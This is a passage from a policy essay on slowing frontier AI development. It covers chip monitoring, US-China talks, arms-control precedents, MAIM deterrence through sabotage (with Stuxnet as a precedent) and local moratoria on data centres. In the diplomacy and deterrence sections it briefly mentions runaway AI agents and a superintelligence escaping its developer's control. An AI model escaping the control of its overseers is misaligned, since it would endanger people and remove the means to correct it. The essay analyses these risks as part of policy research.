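Barnett considers four of the fifteen developments reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible. A government can reverse its decision about inspections, for example, but not the discovery of a better algorithm. The creation of a dangerous model is also almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and developers make many copies during ordinary training. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that no copy was left. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would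 have to monitor small clusters everywhere as well as large data centres.

Barnett gives no date for a point of no return, and warns that governments may not recognise one until they have passed it. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that developers could cross dangerous thresholds in 2027 or 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher falls at the early end of that range, and Barnett would certainly count such a model as dangerous.

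But the definition is very broad. It covers any model that could cause a catastrophe or substantially help to build one that could, even if only after modification. Today's best models arguably qualify already, since they do a growing share of AI research. If so, one window has closed, but governments still have a lot of power over AI, as the order against Fable 5 showed. Restraint is more likely to become gradually harder and less reliable than to become impossible all at once.

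Barnett also looks for ways to restrain AI with high assurance, which makes sense if a single secret project could cause extinction. A government that only wants two more years for safety research can tolerate some hidden chips, and Barnett acknowledges that the proposed measures are less useful to governments willing to accept less safety. Some trends could also make restraint easier. The incidents of 2026 increased support for a slowdown, and better AI models may help inspectors analyse what chips are doing.

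The recommended policies are to track chips, keep their production concentrated, develop ways to monitor them, require developers to report new capabilities, and talk to China. Most of these would be useful even if Barnett is wrong about the window, because a cap on research compute needs much of the same information. Keeping chip production concentrated is harder, since the export controls that Barnett favours also encourage China to make its own chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on China's few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy. He said that China was trying to build its own supply but was probably many years behind.

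### Where diplomacy stands

No government has yet agreed to slow AI. The talks between the United States and China are the most important because the two countries together have authority over nearly all the leading developers.

At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They met again in Washington in September and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly by 17 November who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what should happen after an alert.

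Two days later, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump said the United States opposed international regulation that would stifle AI, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security. But China's account of their meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

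An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other, and regular contact might build some of the trust that a treaty needs, but the channel does not slow anyone's AI training. The agreement on military decisions limits how armed forces use AI, but not how fast developers can improve it.

The other initiatives involve more countries but are no stronger. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The testing might delay a few releases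 by some weeks, but probably would not slow research.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Such a framework could in principle limit development, but the United States is unlikely to accept that, since Trump rejected global regulation four days before Guterres's call.

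The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The compact would limit the speed of development if the G20 interpreted human oversight as a ban on letting AI models build their successors unsupervised, but a general statement of principle would have little effect.

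The staged plan from Scher and colleagues also starts modestly, with transparency and confidence-building, and adds limits later. Barnett suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. Such an exchange would be a better sign of progress towards a slowdown than another declaration, because a treaty with verification would need the same information.

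### Lessons from arms control

The most encouraging precedent is START, a series of treaties that reduced long-range nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites even though they deeply distrusted each other. But the first START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and an AI treaty that took as long would arrive in 2035.

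Governments can reach agreements faster when they are frightened and compliance is easy to check. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated for years over a complete ban on nuclear tests and failed. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they completed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks of talks. They succeeded partly by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. A freeze on chip factories might be a similar compromise. It would not restrict algorithms, but each side could check the other's compliance from a distance.

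The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably reduced the number of countries with nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed it, have nuclear weapons, and so does North Korea, which left. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it might not survive even one superintelligence, so they want much stricter enforcement.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of a treaty without verification. It has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running an enormous weapons programme. These weapons are hard to monitor because small laboratories can develop them with equipment that also has medical uses. Research on algorithms is similarly hard to monitor, but inspectors could find and count large data centres, much as they do missiles. Verification should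 therefore work much better for compute than for research. The difficulty of verifying research is a serious problem for a treaty that has to control both for decades, but less so for one that aims to gain a few years.

Scher and colleagues also cite a 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons as an example of governments banning a dangerous technology early. The protocol is a weak precedent for AI because no government expected to win a war with blinding lasers.

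### Cheating, concentrated power and a permanent ban

How much cheating an agreement can tolerate depends on how long it has to last. According to figures Carlsmith cites, a cheater with a hundredth of the leader's compute would still take years to catch up. If inspectors could keep hidden compute below that level, the agreement could gain several years even if it failed to control research. Military data centres are the hardest to check, because a government that is complying may still have good reasons to keep inspectors out, and its rival cannot then tell whether it is hiding anything.

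A country could also break the agreement openly. The draft treaty lets countries keep their AI chips under supervision, so one that withdrew could start training again quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the parties dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a country that withdrew might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving others much more time to respond. They decided against dismantling so that people could keep using existing AI models, which probably makes countries more willing to sign the treaty but also makes it easier to break.

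Another objection is that the agreement would concentrate too much power. The United States and China would set the rules for everyone else, and governments would monitor researchers and control the largest computers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They would limit the new powers with narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral controls. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen. An authoritarian government could also use the monitoring against its own citizens, even if the treaty prohibited it.

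The ban might also become permanent by accident. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders could require progress on unemployment or geopolitical instability before lifting it, and the world may never solve those problems. The council would need consensus to relax the rules, so either the United States or China could keep them in force for its own reasons. Scher and colleagues prefer to prepare for a long halt because leaders could still end it early, but these rules might make that difficult.

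A fixed term would reduce this danger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. An AI treaty could expire after, say, five years unless its parties renewed it. To avoid an overhang when it expired, the treaty could specify that the training limits would rise in small steps, with inspections continuing throughout.

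## Sabotage by states as a deterrent

Treaties take years, and a government that fears its rival may not be willing to wait. It could instead act alone and try to stop the rival's project through covert interference.

A state might sabotage a rival's AI project simply to delay it, in which case the sabotage works best if the rival never notices. A state that wants to deter its rival has to make the threat known, because it wants the rival to give up the project voluntarily. States that have signed an agreement could also enforce it openly, by announcing the limit and the penalty in advance and acting together against any violator. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recounts, Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an agreement whose members would be willing to use force against a violator. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that states publicly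 agree to punish defectors by more than they gained. A state that had gained superintelligence might be beyond punishment, but Manheim hopes that the superintelligence would take note of the agreement.

A deterrent threat does not fit neatly under either obstruction or awareness-raising. Like awareness-raising, a successful threat changes what a government chooses without withholding anything it needs to develop AI. But it does this by changing the government's view of its rival, and the government may think as highly of AI as before.

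### The argument for MAIM

The best-known plan for deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that if any state made an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals would respond with preventive sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, later defended the plan against its critics. The argument has five steps:

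1. One state's bid for superintelligence threatens every other state. If the state keeps control of the technology, it could invent weapons faster than anyone can respond, and perhaps overcome nuclear deterrence. If it loses control, its allies are in danger too.
2. Other states can see the bid coming. Frontier projects are very large, and intelligence agencies have every reason to watch them.
3. Other states can disrupt the project. Protecting it fully against a major power would cost so much time and money that it would become less competitive.
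4. The threat to disrupt it is credible, because a government that expects to lose its independence will take large risks to prevent that.
5. The leading state therefore holds back, and both sides have a reason to negotiate.

Hendrycks and colleagues meant this as both a forecast and a recommendation. They expect states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone plans for it, and they want to make the resulting standoff safer. Under their proposal, states would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate, start with mild responses, avoid shielding their own projects too heavily, and gradually introduce inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the standoff to last only some years, until better verification can replace it.

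The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because enough of the victim's weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. Each step of the argument has a nuclear counterpart:

| Step | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | A nuclear attack would obviously devastate a country | Superintelligence might bring dominance or disaster, but nobody has seen it |
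| Seeing it | States can detect a missile launch within minutes | AI improves gradually and partly in secret |
| The response | Retaliation would almost certainly work | Sabotage may fail or only cause a delay |
| Credibility | The victim responds to an attack that has already happened | The threatening state has to act first, in peacetime |
| Restraint | Each side keeps its weapons and only has to refrain from using them | The leader has to give up the project itself |

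Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on states being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think MAIM should not be judged as a form of retaliation. This answers some objections, such as that a state might be unable to strike back after an attack, but MAIM still gives up the lack of first-strike advantage that made nuclear deterrence fairly safe.

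### Whether leaders would see a mortal threat

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects that a state far ahead in AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once. It could not rehearse the operation, and the rival could keep changing its arrangements. This is a strong argument about conquest, but nuclear weapons would not protect a state from a superintelligence that had escaped its developer's control.

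Others doubt that any state will get far enough ahead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that China was only about six months behind the United States and might stay close by stealing American models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country whose AI models did all its research could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. If capabilities double every year, a country with a six-month lead has AI 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, but if they double every month, its AI is 64 times as capable. The acceleration that Amodei described in 2026 makes this reply more convincing than when they wrote it.

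Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, argues in Kreps and colleagues' volume that a mistaken fear of defeat could lead to an attack as easily as a justified fear. So far there is little sign of such fear. Mazarr writes that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition, in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Gunitsky (2026) reports in *We're all going to die?* that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That statement shows alarm but falls well short of a threat of sabotage.

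Warning governments about AI could raise the risk of war. Clark (2025) notes in *Import AI 430* that the race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate AI's military potential. The content of the warning probably matters too, because a leader who thinks superintelligence will bring dominance wants to stop only the rival's project, while one who thinks nobody can control it has a reason to stop their own as well.

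### Red lines and hidden projects

A state that threatens sabotage has to set a red line, a point beyond which it will act. Hendrycks has suggested "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". MIRI objects that this leaves almost no margin, because a state would be reacting at the last possible moment. This red line also allows what deterrence theorists call salami slicing, in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response, so it might never be clear that the line has been crossed. When Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research, a rival government could have considered that harmless or a quarter of the way to disaster. A developer that kept a few human supervisors could also deny that its research was fully automated.

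Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the final stage would take months or years, and that vague red lines can still deter. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a military response, and its rivals have avoided testing the limit. This is a fair point, but the comparison is imperfect. A country can stay well away from an ambiguous line by not launching destructive cyberattacks, whereas an AI developer's ordinary work brings it closer to the line with every new model.

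A state that threatens sabotage also has to know what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Wildeford and Delaney worry about secret projects, and about projects that rivals can see but cannot assess. In 2026, even OpenAI's engineers were slow to understand what their own agents were doing, so a foreign intelligence service could easily misjudge a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, correctly, that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, but this does not help a government decide when to act.

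Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular because states need inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but can't get them without a working threat. MIRI would prefer states to draw the line much earlier, around the hardware needed for frontier development, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would make MAIM similar to treaty limits.

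### Whether the threat would be enough

In an earlier commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state gains nothing by giving in, since stopping its project costs about as much as losing it to sabotage. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that success is worth *G*, attempting it costs *c*, sabotage stops the project with probability *q*, and restraint is worth *R*. The state will go ahead if

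(1 − *q*)*G* − *c* > *R*.

With *G* = 100, *c* = 5 and *R* = 0, the threat works only if sabotage is more than 95% likely to succeed. If the rival also promises to hold back, raising the value of restraint to 30, a 65% chance is enough. Adding a punishment of 50 whenever sabotage succeeds lowers the requirement to about 63%, even if restraint is worth nothing. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that an offer can strengthen a threat about as much as a harsh punishment does, with a much lower risk of war.

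MIRI fears that states would resort to punishment anyway, because sabotage alone would probably delay a project without stopping it. In tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other, but both have continued at a slower pace. At the time of MIRI's critique, its writer had not seen a game in which sabotage halted AI development. Such games are better evidence of what players expect than of what would happen. Still, sabotage has gained time in them, even though it has failed as a deterrent.

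Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race, because the state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. This is the clearest way a threat could slow AI without being carried out. But the effect may not last, since a state with a well-protected project has less to fear from the next threat.

### What Stuxnet did to Iran's programme

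The best evidence on how long sabotage can delay a large technical programme comes from Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Journalists and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel. MIRI says the worm affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, similarly estimated in December 2010 that Iran may have had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

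Estimates of the delay range from two years to none. In June 2012, David Sanger reported in The New York Times that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, while other experts were sceptical because Iran's enrichment had recovered. In a 2013 RUSI Journal article, Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence of damage inconclusive and thought the attack may have benefited Iran on balance.

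Analysts disagree partly because they measure different things. Iran lost many centrifuges, but its output of enriched uranium held steady or rose during 2010. Nobody knows how fast the programme would have grown without the sabotage, and Iran's centrifuges often broke down for other reasons. The officials who gave the longest estimates of the delay belonged to the government that had reportedly ordered the operation, so they had a reason to judge it favourably.

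Iran did not give up enrichment after Stuxnet. It replaced the damaged centrifuges within months, added more, and moved its most sensitive production to Fordow, an underground site that it had begun building before anyone discovered the worm. American officials blamed Iran for later cyberattacks on American banks and on Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment, but this followed years of sanctions and negotiation, so it is hard to give Stuxnet much credit. The United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in 2025.

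If the longest estimates are right, a similar delay in AI would be worth far more than anything companies have achieved by themselves. But the length of the delay would depend on the scale of the damage. By Tadepalli's formula for research speed, a developer that lost 11% of its research compute and no researchers would continue at about 95% of its earlier pace. Iran also had to replace specialised machines under sanctions, an obstacle that would not hold back an American developer.

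### The risk of escalation

The United States could attack Iran's nuclear programme without fearing nuclear retaliation, but neither the United States nor China could rule it out when sabotaging the other. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this would ignore China's threat of sabotage.

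Mueller thinks that major wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter because the harm they do is so obvious. Small or deniable attacks are harder to prevent, though they tend to achieve less. The danger is that one such attack leads to another. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that each side would study the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, leading to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

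The difficulty of attributing sabotage makes this worse. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whoever the saboteur may be. But they also want early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous act can't do that reliably, because the victim may mistake it for an accident or blame the wrong country. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has less hope of catching up. If Russia acted and the United States blamed China, the sabotage could start a conflict between the United States and China.

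Delaney also put rough probabilities on the argument, in a version in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it:

- There is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack.
- If that happened, there is about a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

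Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI as its proponents expect. They also give about a 17% chance that China acts and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The estimates are one analyst's guesses, but they make success only about one and a half times as likely as a confrontation between nuclear powers, which is worrying. Even success involves real sabotage. Delaney adds that the United States might never race if it expected to back down, which would be deterrence in the full sense.

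RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* puts the probability of war as low in absolute terms. It finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop another state from gaining one. This weakens the case for MAIM as a way of slowing AI, because a state protecting its monopoly would hold back the countries behind it and leave its own project, the most advanced, untouched.

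### Agreement or hardened projects

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a natural route to cooperation. Rivals who can stop each other's projects have something to bargain with, and neither is likely to accept a halt that it can't enforce. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise finds that, with some changes, a regime of mutual threats would resemble a global off switch, with countries monitoring each other closely and able to stop dangerous work. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. American leaders could then present a slowdown as a response to their own safety concerns to avoid looking weak.

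The threatened state could instead protect its projects, hide their progress and promise severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to mutual deterrence because it slows both sides, but warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain as a deterrent. In that case, the added protection would make any later confrontation more dangerous.

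Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as proof of hostile intentions. But developers also need protection from thieves, and many people who want to slow AI are asking for more of it. Observers abroad may find it hard to tell whether a developer is guarding against theft or preparing a bid for dominance.

Two plans from RAND would protect AI projects and drop the threat of sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, and to prepare their societies for the harm that AI may cause. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, and say their strategy does not restrict the pace of progress. Both plans would probably make war less likely than MAIM would, but they offer little to people who think the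 main danger is superintelligence itself.

A government can start hardening its projects against sabotage immediately and without anyone's consent, while an agreement needs a partner and probably years of talks. Threatening sabotage without offering anything in return is therefore more likely to produce hardened, secret projects than a treaty. Sabotage would be more useful as a last resort for enforcing an agreement that both sides already wanted. The red line would be a published limit, inspectors would supply the evidence, and a state facing enforcement would know who was acting and what it had to do to make them stop.

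## Opposition to data centres

Lawful obstruction of a data centre withholds the land, permits or electricity it needs. For example, a county board can deny a developer computing capacity by voting down a planning application, without the risk of war that sabotage between nuclear powers carries. The term excludes the threats and shootings that have accompanied a few of these disputes.

Residents can object at planning hearings, or sue if they think officials broke the planning rules. Councils can change the zoning. In several counties, including Loudoun and Fairfax in Virginia, landowners used to have a right to build data centres but now need a special permit, with noise studies and public hearings, according to Tech Policy Press. A moratorium suspends new approvals, usually for 45 days to a year, while planners write rules on matters such as noise, substations and who pays for the grid,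 according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026). In June 2026, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, chose a permanent ban, the first that American voters had approved, according to McGuireWoods (2026). State governments can refuse permits or grid connections statewide, and Congress could halt construction nationally.

### Residents and campaigners

Most opponents are not trying to slow AI. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) cites a March Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Opponents' most common concern was water and energy use, followed by quality of life, higher bills and pollution, especially noise. Some opponents have wider aims. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) adds AI's threat to jobs to these concerns, and BriefTea's *US data center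 projects worth $200 billion stalled* reports that the Climate Emergency Fund has put half its money towards local groups.

A single refusal has the same effect whatever the opponents' motives, but their motives affect what happens next. A resident worried about bills may drop the objection if the developer pays for the new power lines, and one worried about noise may be content if the project moves thirty miles away. Neither outcome would satisfy a campaigner who wants AI companies to have less compute. According to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), Pennsylvania now requires developers to fund their own energy infrastructure, meet environmental standards and get the local government's consent. These rules address most of the residents' complaints, but a developer that can afford to comply can still build.

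Residents have little reason to care what a data centre is for, so they may block one that stores company records but not one that trains frontier models. But concern about water and electricity bills can turn a majority against a data centre even in towns where few people have thought about superintelligence.

### How much opposition has stopped

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* gives an earlier total, and The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives the total for all of 2025. Fortune (2026) gives the number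 of opposition groups at the end of 2025, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives figures for the second quarter of 2026.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Active groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to early 2025 | – | $64 billion | 142 |
| All of 2025 | – | $156 billion | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

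The number of groups more than doubled in three months and then hardly changed. Even so, the projects disrupted in the second quarter made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

These totals combine blocked and delayed projects. Only the first report's public summary gives separate figures, with $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the blocked share was also 28% in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of the $130 billion. Data Center Watch sells more detailed reports, mostly of interest to people worried about political risk, so it has some commercial reason to define disruption broadly.

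*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae, a climate company that counts only projects that stopped, found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, worth $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five, though they may have had other problems besides local opposition.

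The claim that over 500 local governments have restricted building is harder to confirm. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) gives the highest count, 632 jurisdictions. It draws on the records of local government meetings and comes from a company that sells such data. In August, McGuireWoods put the number with bans or restrictions at more than 100. Hunter gives the best-documented figure: by early November, the DIGS lab, a University of Virginia research group, had reviewed more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states. A total above 500 is plausible if it includes expired moratoria and ordinary zoning limits, but not as a count of moratoria now in force. The United States has roughly 39,000 counties, cities and townships, so even 632 would be less than 2% of them.

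The DIGS lab reviewed 73 new moratoria from June, 66 from July, 57 from August and only 28 from September. In November, voters still approved 33 of 34 local measures to restrict data centres and rejected all 13 that favoured them.

### From a refused site to slower AI

Refusing permission for a data centre slows frontier AI development only if the project would probably have gone ahead otherwise and the developer cannot find the same capacity elsewhere by the same date. Some of that capacity must also have been meant for frontier research, since many data centres only serve customers or store files.

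Most moratoria don't delay any data centres. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports a project-by-project check by SemiAnalysis, a research company that follows the chip industry. About 21 gigawatts of planned data centres are in areas with a moratorium, but only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, are likely to be late. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027.

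The audit found that moratoria tend not to cover the site or permit a project depends on, or not to last long enough to delay it. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that Independence County, Arkansas, has suspended data centres until 2031, although nobody had proposed one there. In Charlotte, North Carolina, a 150-day moratorium exempts existing projects, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). A developer still designing a site might not need an approval within those 150 days.

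By a rough calculation, delaying 2.3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by a year would have little effect on AI progress overall. The calculation assumes that all of this capacity was due at the start of 2027, that the shortage falls evenly on every developer and use, and that no older data centres exist. Research compute would then be 6% lower for a year. By Tadepalli's formula, with the same researchers, software progress would run at about 97% of its normal speed, and developers would lose about 10 days. If AI models did nearly all the research, developers would lose about 22 days. Counting older data centres would make both figures smaller. If all three projects belonged to one developer, that company would lose much more time, but the main result might be a change in which company leads.

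The audit leaves out refusals of individual projects and a statewide pause in Texas, so the total effect of opposition is larger. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) mentions an earlier estimate that 10 to 15 gigawatts of 2027 capacity were at risk of delay. If all of that capacity opened a year late, the same calculation would give a loss of 47 to 74 days. This is probably far too high, because a project at risk may still open on time, and checking each project gives better evidence than a general estimate of risk.

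EconoTimes also reports that most projects due in 2027 are already under way, while those planned for 2028 or later are more exposed. Since serious opposition began only in 2026, it will have most of its effect from 2028. Anyone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher by about May 2027 would expect that to be too late, but opposition could achieve more if dangerous capabilities arrive in the 2030s.

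### When a project moves

Suppose a developer has 1,200 megawatts of data centres and plans to open another 300 in January 2028. The county refuses, so the developer has to arrange land, permits and a grid connection in another county, and opens nine months late. For those nine months it has 20% less compute than it planned. If research keeps the same share of the total, Tadepalli's formula implies that software progress runs at about 90% of the planned speed, so the nine-month building delay sets software progress back by less than a month.

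The loss depends on what else is in short supply:

| After the refusal | Compute missing | For how long | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project opens in another county | 20% | 9 months | About 26 days |
| It also rents 200 megawatts meanwhile | 7% | 9 months | About 8 days |
| The chips were not due until October anyway | None | – | None |
| The new site has no power until January 2030 | 20% | 2 years | About 70 days |

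The developer could also avoid the loss by taking compute from its customers instead of its researchers, though this would reduce its revenue. The formula covers only research, so the table leaves out any single training run too large for the older data centres.

Renting is harder than the second row suggests. The property firm CBRE found that the main American markets had 10.9 gigawatts of capacity in the first half of 2026 and a vacancy rate of 1.4% (Vincent, 2026). That leaves about 150 megawatts empty, less than the developer in the example wants to rent. A rich developer could still outbid other tenants, who would then bear most of the delay.

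Better algorithms cancel the delay from a blocked data centre only if the shortage pushes researchers to find savings they would otherwise have missed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer could make up for a 20% shortage in about two and a half months. But it would have made those improvements anyway, and would have gone further with the extra data centre.

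If chips are the scarcest input, blocking one site mostly changes where the chips go. If electricity is scarcest, the effect depends on whether the refusal also keeps the power from other developers. A state can do this by no longer connecting data centres to the grid. When a county rejects a data centre, the electricity stays on the regional grid, and the next project can apply for it.

Electricity seems to be very scarce. Denning cites an estimate by the analytics firm Currence that perhaps half of the data centres due to start operating in 2026 would be late, with trouble getting power a big reason and local resistance another. Morgan Stanley expects developers to be short of 32 gigawatts by 2028, according to EconoTimes. Opposition adds the least delay to projects that were already waiting for power, because the two delays run at the same time, and the most when it closes off one of the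 few sites with power available.

A moratorium could also cause chips to pile up in storage, but developers would have to build somewhere to install them before they could catch up.

### State and national moratoria

A statewide moratorium is harder to get around than a county's. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose one. Her order halts new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Large projects in the state, including data centres, were seeking more than 12 gigawatts of grid connections. By December, a bill with stringent permanent rules was on its way to the governor (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

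Texas matters more because developers are building so much there, but its pause was brief. Governor Greg Abbott announced a moratorium on approvals in September, lost the election in November and lifted the moratorium by the end of that month. Hawking (2026), in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*, notes that the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature could pass protections. She takes office in January, which gives developers some weeks to hurry applications through, so announcing a pause in advance may even speed up some projects.

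Maine's legislature approved an 18-month moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. Oregon's governor asked the environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. A Virginia senator has proposed a three-year halt. Virginia has long had the world's largest concentration of data centres, so a halt there would affect far more construction than most measures that have passed.

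In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause all new AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) said it was widely expected to fail. Some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium after the midterm elections, which improves its chances in the House, but President Trump would almost certainly veto it.

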